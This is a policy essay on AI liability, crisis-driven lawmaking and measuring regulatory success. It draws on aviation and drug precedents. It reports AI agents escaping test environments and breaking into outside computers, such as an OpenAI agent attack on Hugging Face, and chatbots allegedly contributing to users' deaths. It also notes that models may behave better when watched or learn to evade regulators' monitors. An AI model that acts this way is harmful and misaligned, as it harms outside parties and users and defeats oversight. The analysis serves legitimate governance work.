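In the best-known American case, Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI over his suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others brought by families, on undisclosed terms. The families avoided a long trial, but other parents were left without a ruling on whether a chatbot's developer is responsible for a user's suicide.

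By mid-October Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, according to Kahn. A company can therefore run out of money after harm much smaller than a catastrophe. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims must compete with its other creditors for payment.

OpenAI faces a growing number of suits. It has denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death and argued that he misused ChatGPT. Another user's mother claims that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

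The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI later that month. They allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. No court has yet tested whether this contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). The parents also argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court accepted that argument, it could compare the chatbot's advice with what a competent doctor would have said, which is a much clearer standard than reasonable care in designing a language model.

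Lawsuits over agents are newer. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by the end of September, OpenAI had been sued over its agents' attacks and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question.

The Hugging Face incident shows which facts might decide such a case. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stresses that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. This would help OpenAI against a claim under the main US anti-hacking law, which requires intent. It is a weak defence against a negligence claim, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and was testing their ability to attack computers, so it had good reason to expect that they might attack the wrong ones. OpenAI also took nearly a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, according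 to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026).

Porcaro would avoid the argument about care by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting, for which US courts impose strict liability. He argues that no developer can fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure. But courts usually reserve this category for activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and a simple check of the internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's three break-ins. The rule also traditionally covers physical harm, not stolen data or the cost of rebuilding a server. A legislature could extend the rule more cleanly than a court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

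### Proving that the AI caused the harm

Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose that 30 in every million users of a chatbot would kill themselves anyway, and that the chatbot raises the number to 40. It caused 10 of the 40 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 25%. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. With no other evidence, every family would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 10 deaths its chatbot caused.

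If the chatbot raised the number to 70, it would have caused 40 of the 70 deaths, or 57%. Every family could then win, and the company would pay for 30 deaths it did not cause. One solution is to make the company pay each family in proportion to the probability that the chatbot caused the death, as a few courts have done in cases about disease. Another is to presume causation for listed injuries, as the vaccine fund does.

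Chatbot conversations can provide much better evidence than these averages. A jury can read what a chatbot told a teenager in the last hour of his life, whereas a painkiller leaves no comparable record of whether it caused a heart attack. Families therefore need access to the logs, and a law that protects incident reports should not let companies withhold the underlying records from victims.

### Whether following the rules should be a defence

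Companies that submit to regulation often want protection from lawsuits in return. American law treats medical devices and drugs differently in this respect. In 2008 the Supreme Court blocked most suits over the safety of medical devices that had been through the FDA's full approval process. A year later it upheld an award of about $7 million to a musician who had lost her forearm after an injection of a nausea drug, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. The manufacturer could have strengthened the warning itself and was likely to learn of new dangers before the FDA did.

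AI developers, like that manufacturer, are the first to see their products' failures. Compliance with regulation would make sense as a complete defence only if a regulator had examined the specific risk and kept its assessment up to date, which no AI regulator does yet. Compliance could still protect a company from punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, but the company would have to compensate the victims. Under the EU's stricter new rules, compliance is a defence only if the law required the feature that made the product defective, and a breach of mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume a defect.

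### Developers who publish their models

Liability is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because the developer cannot see or control what users do with their copies. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Strict liability might also lead AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business, perhaps because a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes would rather do the work itself.

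The EU exempts free and open-source software from product liability if people supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a product it sells is liable for that product. The exemption protects hobbyists and researchers, and claimants can still sue the company that chose the model and earned money from it. These rules don't address harm by a criminal who downloads the model directly.

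Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to stay responsible for harm that other people do with their systems. They point out that nuclear operators with inadequate security are liable for harm caused by outsiders. The comparison works well for a developer that lets someone steal its model's weights. For a developer that publishes the weights, a fairer test would be whether it should have decided against publishing, given its own evaluations. Even then, the developer could argue that whoever caused the harm would have used a rival's model.

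Some victims will have nobody to sue. The developer may be abroad, and the person running the agent may be anonymous. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability does not cover AI agents with no owner, and proposes a kind of credit system for them. A credit record would not compensate victims, such as a hospital that loses its computers for a week, but governments could pay them from a fund if they had collected the money from developers before the attack.

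## Writing new law after a disaster

Most countries would need a new statute to impose strict liability for AI break-ins, set up a compensation fund or create a clear power to halt a model. Legislatures often find time for such statutes only after a focusing event (a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda). The event also pressures them to act before anyone has established what went wrong.

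### Why disasters lead to laws

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a new law needs a problem that politicians take seriously, a worked-out proposal and enough political support, all at the same time. A disaster supplies the problem and may change the politics, but it rarely supplies the proposal. People who have pressed an idea for years therefore have a large advantage over people who start thinking about one only when the disaster happens.

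Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares how Congress reacted to several kinds of disaster. Earthquakes led to more discussion of policy than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had an organised case ready. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests worse to come, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition well, but suicides linked to chatbots fit it badly because they come to light one at a time, often months later. Yet Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, so a slow series of deaths can evidently lead legislators to act too.

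Public attention can fade before a law passes. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm about a problem rises quickly, then falls as people realise what solving it would cost. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, Congress passed no major law on offshore safety. The Interior Department reorganised its regulator but did not finish its main rule on controlling wells until 2016, and it relaxed parts of that rule in 2019. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists the spill, with a question mark, as a case of limited or cosmetic change.

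Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese have the opposite worry, that legislators act too fast. They argue, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, that politicians blame regulation first, rely on incomplete facts and use the occasion to revive pet projects. They add that a disaster does not prove the rules had failed. Even careful oil drilling carries some risk, so an occasional spill can happen under good rules. This warning is fair but applies less to an accident with a simple, avoidable cause, such as someone mistakenly leaving a test environment connected to the internet.

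The best comparative evidence comes from *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), which contains ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to new institutions and stricter standards. The editors mostly chose crises that led to some change, so the book cannot show how often that happens. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), lists Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and mass shootings in the United States, as possible cases where little changed. It also notes that Congress created its acid rain programme in 1990 without a crisis.

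Balleisen suggests that significant reform is more likely when the harm is severe, when there are clear villains and victims, when people feel it could happen to them, and when similar crises keep happening. Reform is also more likely if the government had already invested in a proposal that opponents were blocking. Carrigan and Coglianese would call some of those proposals pet projects. Both descriptions fit the requirement to prove a drug's benefit, which Congress added to drug law after thalidomide.

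### How long it has taken

| Disaster | Time until the law | When a main requirement applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sulfanilamide poisonings, autumn 1937 | About 8 months (June 1938) | At once |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn in West Germany in November 1961 | About 11 months (October 1962) | At once for new drugs, but more than 20 years for some already on sale |
| Vioxx, withdrawn in September 2004 | 3 years (September 2007) | 2016, when the FDA fully launched its Sentinel monitoring system |
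| Colgan Air crash, February 2009 | 18 months (August 2010) | July 2013 for the minimum number of pilot hours |
| First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | 26 months (December 2020) | In stages from 2020 |
| Washington collision, January 2025 | No law after 22 months | 2031, under the bill agreed in December 2026 |

The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 passed fastest, and in both cases Congress already had a bill. Reformers had been trying to replace the old food and drug law since 1933, and Senator Kefauver was already investigating drug companies before the thalidomide scandal. The FDA's power to charge drug companies fees expires every five years, and Congress attached the Vioxx reforms to the 2007 renewal. Kingdon noted that scheduled renewals can create an opening for reform, just as a disaster can.

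Delay can also improve a law. In February 2026, the NTSB objected that the House bill on the Washington collision did not go far enough on ADS-B In, the collision-warning equipment. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says that the final text, which negotiators announced on 7 December, requires the equipment on all aircraft. The text also narrows an exception that had let military aircraft fly near the airport without broadcasting their position. Funk (2026), in *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, says the requirement covers all military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions. Airlines and other operators would have until 2031 to comply, according to Blair (2026), in *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash*.

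The victims' families had campaigned throughout. Families can keep pressing for change long after newspapers stop covering a crash, which may be why aviation laws still pass two years later. No comparable group campaigns for the companies whose systems AI agents entered.

### The Colgan rule

In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. Congress responded by requiring every airline pilot to hold the highest grade of licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Co-pilots had previously needed about 250 hours.

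Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 flight hours when they crashed. The NTSB blamed the captain's reaction and did not recommend raising the minimum hours. Supporters of the rule point out that Colgan hired the captain with only about 600 hours, and that the new law would have required him to gain far more experience elsewhere first. But he had gained over 2,500 hours since then and still reacted wrongly.

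The FAA's own analysis found no measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. A group of universities studied 2,156 pilots hired by regional airlines between 2005 and 2009 and found that those with 500 to 1,000 flight hours were among the best performers in airline training. However, the universities train pilots, so they had an interest in a lower minimum, and doing well in training does not necessarily mean having fewer crashes.

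The rule may have prevented some accidents, but nobody has produced good evidence that it did. Pilots' unions and the victims' families point to the excellent safety record since the crash, but more than four years of that record came before the rule took effect. European airlines also have a very good record, and they hire co-pilots with a few hundred hours of flying experience. The unions also have a financial interest in the rule, because a shortage of pilots raises pay.

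The same law required better training in recovering from stalls, which was much closer to the cause of the crash. Airlines had until 2019 to provide it. A database of pilots' records, which would have shown Colgan that its captain had failed several flight tests, needed a rule that the FAA did not finish until 2021. The hours requirement took effect sooner because Congress wrote the number into the law and made it apply after three years even if the FAA had not finished its own rule. The number has also been hard to change. In 2023 the House considered letting pilots count more simulator time towards it, then dropped the idea.

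### How a safety rule can cost lives

In the United States, a child under two can fly on a parent's lap. The National Transportation Safety Board has long wanted to require a separate seat with a child restraint, particularly since a baby flying without one died in a 1989 crash at Sioux City, Iowa. But parents would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is far more dangerous per mile.

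Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman (2003) estimated that the rule would prevent about 0.4 child deaths in air crashes a year. If more than about 5–10% of the affected families drove instead of flying, the extra road deaths would outnumber the lives saved. Even if nobody switched, each dollar the rule added to a family's round trip would add $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death, so an extra $200 per trip would mean about $1.3 billion per death prevented.

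The result depends on how many families would drive. The NTSB disputed that many would, but the FAA accepted the argument that they would and decided against the rule in 2005. The case is an example of how safety rules can create new risks, a problem that Abdukadirov, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, examines in a study. An AI law could do the same if it made the leading companies' models so expensive or restricted that users moved to open-weight models with weaker safeguards.

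### AI legislation up to December 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act; President Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
| 4 June 2026 | Two House members propose overriding state AI laws for three years |
| July 2026 | Illinois requires audits of large developers; the EU postpones most of the AI Act's high-risk rules |
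| 14 September 2026 | News emerges of a Senate draft that would let the government block models |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress; China promises faster AI legislation; a UK committee lists ten gaps in the law |
| 1 January 2027 | The New York and Illinois laws take effect |

The September accord, the main federal response to the summer's incidents, is a set of company promises rather than a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that companies had already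 taken or promised some of these steps. Duball found no means of enforcement in the accord.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. Congress did not turn those promises into law, which is a discouraging precedent for the new accord. The accord does at least say that it may make sense to do so "over time". It might also give the FTC grounds for a deception case against a company that ignored it, if a court found the accord's promises specific enough.

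Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, and Trump opposed regulation.

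Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the day of the accord (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill, while the Senate passed his bills on health-care cyber-security and the tax agency's customer service (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and plenty of proposals, but lacked the political support.

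Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the newly elected Congress could pass a federal standard but not end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

The hardest dispute is over whether a federal law should override state laws. Companies would prefer one set of rules for a product they sell nationwide, and a small developer can't easily follow 50. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but lawmakers keep proposing to override state laws. The June proposal came from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act with its outside audits. It would have overridden state laws for three years and written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).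 A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The Senate draft would also override state laws, according to Stan.

In September, twenty organisations asked Senate leaders to set binding national standards as a minimum and let states go further, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Their argument is strong for now, because state laws impose enforceable duties and Congress has passed none to replace them. Differing state laws could remain in place for a long time, as they have for data breaches. California's data-breach law took effect in 2003 and the last state followed in 2018, but Congress has never passed a general equivalent.

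The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, before the incidents, and then postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. The technical standards meant to set out how companies should comply were late, so the law was not ready for use even though it was passed early.

The ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in British law are:

- no definition of acceptable harms and risks;
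- no legal right for the government to get access to models;
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company;
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
- no compulsory incident reporting;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- inadequate liability and compensation;
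- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee thinks no single law would be enough. It suggests combining specific rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. The general duty would cover dangers that Parliament had not foreseen, though courts might take years to settle what it required. The recommendations do not bind the government.

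China listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in favour of narrower rules. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Rugaber and colleagues report that China and the United States agreed in late September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later Trump played down cooperation, asking why he would want to do anything when America was leading.

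### Drafting a law that someone can correct

A legislature can write emergency powers before it needs them, while it has time to debate their limits. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations immediately, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. A power to halt an AI model could work the same way. Balleisen and colleagues also recommend standing expert investigators, because a government that sets up an inquiry only after a disaster may legislate before the inquiry has reported.

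The law professor Roberta Romano recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States* summarises her view that these clauses would give officials a second chance to get a crisis-driven law right once the pressure has passed.

Renewal can become routine. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A sunset clause can also end a useful law by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protected companies that shared technical details of attacks, expired during a budget dispute in September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. The FDA's fees are a better model, because both the agency and the drug companies lose if Congress lets the fees expire. An expiry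 date would also be a sensible limit on a federal override of state AI laws, because the states would get their powers back if Congress had passed nothing better by then.

A review clause is safer than a sunset clause because the law stays in force, but the clause is easier to ignore. The Mercatus Center's *How Well Do Federal Regulations Actually Work?* argues that after decades of presidential orders to review old rules, US agencies still fail to produce useful measures of how well those rules work. The centre generally favours less regulation, but official auditors have found problems too. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office reported that nine agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews in about six years. Reviews required by law usually led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. Agencies often lacked the data they needed.

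Even a good review can take years to have an effect. The GDPR required the European Commission to report on the law by May 2020. The report came out a month late and identified problems with cross-border cases. The Commission proposed a remedy in 2023, and the new deadlines for those cases will not apply until April 2027.

The Washington collision bill has a more promising design because it specifies a question, the data and a reviewer outside the agency. It requires the Government Accountability Office to compare how often agencies use the exemption from broadcasting before and after the reform, and an inspector general to audit the FAA's oversight. The exceptions must also be reviewed every year. An AI law could similarly require an outside body to compare how often agents escaped from test environments before and after a containment rule.

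The numbers in a law are the part most likely to go out of date. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk above a set amount of computation, and the Commission can change that amount without a new law. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The European approach is quicker, though companies will lobby the Commission to raise the threshold. A legislature could make that lobbying less effective by letting the regulator lower the threshold on its own but requiring a legislative vote to raise it.

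## Measuring whether a response worked

An outside body that counts AI agents' escapes before and after a containment rule can still reach the wrong conclusion. The count may rise because companies have started looking harder for escapes, or fall because the year before was unusually bad. To judge a response, an evaluator has to name the harm it should reduce, measure that harm relative to the amount of risky activity, compare the result with what would probably have happened without the response, and separate the response's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time.

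### From a harm to a comparison

A rule that makes developers seal off their test environments is meant to reduce how often agents get into other people's computers. Companies with a written containment policy are easier to count than these intrusions, but a company can have a good policy and still have a misconfigured server.

The number of break-ins then has to be divided by a measure of how much risky activity took place. Anthropic's July search found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 with internet access, nine of 43 runs led to unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders. The two figures count slightly different things, but much of the gap probably comes from the test conditions, since an agent without a working connection can't attack an outside company. If a regulator divided break-ins by all runs,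 a company could halve its rate by adding enough harmless tests to double the total. It would be better to divide by the number of runs with a live internet connection.

The hardest part is usually finding a fair comparison. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that airlines on its safety audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. This doesn't show that audits prevent accidents, because well-funded airlines with newer aircraft can pass an audit more easily and would probably have been safer even without one. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by assigning factories to groups at random.

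Governments can rarely assign laws at random, but they can estimate a law's effect when it takes effect at different times in different places or applies only on one side of a sharp cut-off. The estimate that breach-notification laws cut identity theft by 6.1% relied on states adopting them in different years, and the study of aircraft liability relied on the 18-year age limit. Comparing states would work less well for frontier AI, because a developer that changes its testing to satisfy New York will probably change it everywhere.

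### How counts mislead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new law makes companies both safer and more honest.

| | Before the law | After the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | 200 | 150 |
| Share that companies report | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 40 | 90 |

If a law increases the share of incidents that are reported, reports can more than double while incidents fall by a quarter. A minister who saw only the reports would think the law had failed. This problem is worst where the reporting rate starts very low, as with drug side effects, because a rise from 6% to 12% would double the count even if the number of side effects stayed the same.

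Officials can estimate what share of incidents companies report by comparing company reports with a second, independent list. Suppose outside researchers find 30 incidents a year. Before the law, six of the 30 also appear in company reports, which suggests that companies report 20% of incidents and that their 40 reports come from a total of about 200. Afterwards, 18 of the 30 appear, which suggests that companies report 60% and that their 90 reports come from a total of about 150. This method assumes that the incidents researchers find are no more likely than others to be in company reports. Both lists tend to contain the biggest incidents, so the estimated totals will usually be too low. An inspector can avoid that bias by reading a random sample of company logs.

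A response is also hard to judge after an unusually bad year, because the next year will probably be better anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. IATA counted 394 deaths on board aircraft in 2025, up from 244 in 2024, and two crashes accounted for over 77% of the 2025 deaths. A rule that governments adopted in response could look successful in 2026 even if it did nothing, because two crashes that deadly seldom happen in the same year.

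Comparing several years of data helps, but detecting a change in rare events can take many years. If an average year has 10 incidents and a law cuts that to 7.5, chance variation from year to year is larger than the effect. An evaluator would need about 11 years of data from before the law and 11 from after it to have even a 50% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. With 1,000 incidents a year, the same 25% cut would be obvious after one year. This is a good reason to count near misses, which are more common, provided that reducing them also reduces serious harm.

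Several changes can also happen at once. Critics of the research on antidepressant warnings pointed out that manufacturers were cutting their promotion of the drugs at about the same time. To separate the effects, an evaluator can look for a group that only one of the changes affected, but sometimes no such group exists.

Finally, one kind of harm can fall while others rise. *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) examined 558 US airline mishaps. The share involving pilot error fell from 42% in 1983–87 to 25% in 1998–2002, but the overall mishap rate stayed fairly stable, so mishaps without pilot error must have become more common. With AI, harm can also move to another product. If a rule causes people who want sexualised images to switch from Grok to an open-weight model, the number of these images on X will fall by more than the total number.

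### Aviation's safety record

Aviation is a good case for practising this kind of measurement because its records go back decades and crashes are hard to hide. In 1959, at the start of the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to Boeing data cited by Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit. By 1969 the rate was below five. In 2025 it was 0.09, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

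Even in aviation, the figures depend on which crashes are counted. Airbus left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Including it would raise Airbus's 2025 accident rate by a third. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) also left it out, and so gives 67 deaths on board that year. IATA's figure of 394 includes it, along with crashes of propeller-driven airliners.

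IATA's definition of an accident includes cases where an aircraft has more than $1 million of damage. That threshold has not changed since 2005, so inflation has gradually added milder accidents to the count and made progress look smaller than it was. An AI law that defines incidents by their cost in dollars would have the same problem.

*Airline safety: Still getting better?*, a paper by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, uses a simpler measure, the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die. MIT News' *Study* gives their worldwide figures:

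| Period | Boardings per death |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying has roughly halved every decade. Flying became more than twice as safe in the ten years after 1978, so a safety law passed that year would have appeared to work even if it had no effect.

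### Who deserves the credit

In 1996, the crashes of ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800 killed 340 people in the United States. A White House commission responded by setting a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). The FAA and the industry then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which analyses safety data and develops fixes that airlines adopt voluntarily. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008.

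That figure must be an estimate of underlying risk rather than a comparison of the two years' deaths, because no passenger died in a US airline crash in either 1998 or 2008. The estimate is based on few events. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents, which together equal 13.9 "full planeloads". On this kind of measure, a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one, and a crash that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. The total averages about 0.6 a year, so a single crash that kills everyone aboard adds more than an average year's total.

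The period also ends just before the Colgan Air crash of February 2009, but the improvement is still large over a longer period. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports 71 fatal accidents on US airlines in 1983–2000 and 23 in 2001–2017. The fatal accident rate fell by about 80%, while the rate for all accidents fell by only 28%.

If US risk had followed the worldwide trend, it would have fallen by 50% in ten years rather than the reported 83%. The team could plausibly have contributed to the difference. The FAA attributes the fall to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

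There is good evidence that newer aircraft designs are safer. Airbus calculates that, over ten years, jets with electronic displays and flight computers had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. The newest generation, whose software also stops pilots from exceeding safe limits, had 0.04. Both generations were flying in the same decade, so better training across the industry can't explain the gap. But older jets often carry cargo and may fly for poorer airlines, which could explain part of it. Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025.

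The clearest evidence comes from one device, which warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working version had ever had such an accident. But even this success had several causes, since engineers had to invent the device, the FAA had to make airlines install it, and pilots had to learn to obey it.

Data sharing helped too. Pilots' voluntary reports revealed that the device sometimes gave alarms they thought were false, and that they were responding to it less. The safety team developed two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell. Pilots' distrust of the warnings was dangerous. In 2012 the crew of a Sukhoi jet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off the warnings because they thought they were false, and the jet hit a mountain, killing all 45 people aboard.

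Private flying is a rough test of whether a safety committee is enough. It has a similar joint committee in the United States, but its fatal accident rate had stagnated for over a decade, according to FLYING, an aviation magazine. Critics say safety programmes mostly reach pilots who are already careful. Private pilots also have less training and simpler aircraft, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that sharing data works best when large, professional organisations can act on it.

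Better measurement from the start might have shown more clearly which aviation safety measures worked. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 audit by Congress's watchdog, found that five teams in the wider government programme had begun putting fixes in place, but only one had a way to measure whether its fixes worked. Aviation's record is therefore strong evidence for the combination of measures but much weaker evidence for any one of them.

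### How far AI resembles the older industries

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that comparing two fields can be useful even when they differ, because it can show that a policy would not transfer. The same is true of comparisons with aviation, medicines and data protection.

| Condition | Aviation | Medicines | Data protection | AI |
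| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are failures frequent and visible? | Rare, but obvious | Common, but often look like ordinary illness | Common, often hidden | Grok's images were public; most agent break-ins were hidden |
| Can investigators trace the cause? | Usually | Often only by comparing many patients | Often, with good logs | They can often trace the actions, but less often why the model took them |
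| How fast does the product change? | Over years | Hardly at all | Within weeks | Within weeks |
| How many firms are there? | Few large manufacturers, many airlines | Hundreds | Millions | Few frontier developers, many firms that use their models |
| Can anyone recall it? | Yes | Mostly | Not data that others have copied | Hosted models yes, open weights no |
| Does it cross borders? | Yes, under shared rules | Yes, with national approval | Yes, with conflicting rules | Yes, with few shared rules |
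| Do people or products adapt to the rule? | People do | Companies and doctors do | Companies do | Companies, users and the agents themselves may |

Officials can judge a response to frequent, visible harms, such as Grok's images, by comparing the harms before and after it. This doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because its absence is weak evidence that a law is working. Officials can count warning signs instead, but they don't yet know which signs matter. Aviation has the same problem when it adopts something radically new. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) covers changes so novel that nobody can extrapolate their effect on safety from current data.

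AI is harder to evaluate than aircraft or drugs because it changes faster. A developer may replace its model several times before a law has two years of results, so incidents could fall because the new model is better rather than because of the law. Recording the model version with every incident would let an evaluator compare versions, as Airbus compares generations of aircraft.

Because there are few frontier developers, evaluators can more easily collect data from all of them, but they have few companies to compare. If a law covers five companies and one improves, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the law or a new head of security was responsible.

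Whether a product can be recalled depends on who controls it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company immediately suspended its self-driving tests. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with tools for making deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), which people had copied thousands of times before any regulator intervened. Aviation's experience with stop orders is therefore a useful guide for ChatGPT or Fable, but a poor one for a model whose weights are public.

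A country's count of AI incidents may fall because a company has moved its riskiest tests abroad. To detect this, governments would need to share figures that use the same definitions.

The biggest difference from aviation is that an AI model may adapt to inspection by behaving better while it is watched. If a developer trains its models against the monitor that a regulator uses, the models may learn to avoid detection, and the official incident rate would then fall without the models becoming safer. Regulators therefore need to keep some checks secret and change them often. Companies can adapt too. Ansari points out that rules based on training computation may miss capabilities that developers fit into small models for consumer hardware.

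### What AI incident databases can measure

Public databases are the only broad record of AI failures so far. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors approve each report and match it to an incident. Most reports are press articles, and several can describe the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. Counting reports instead of incidents would therefore give too much weight to accidents that received heavy press coverage.

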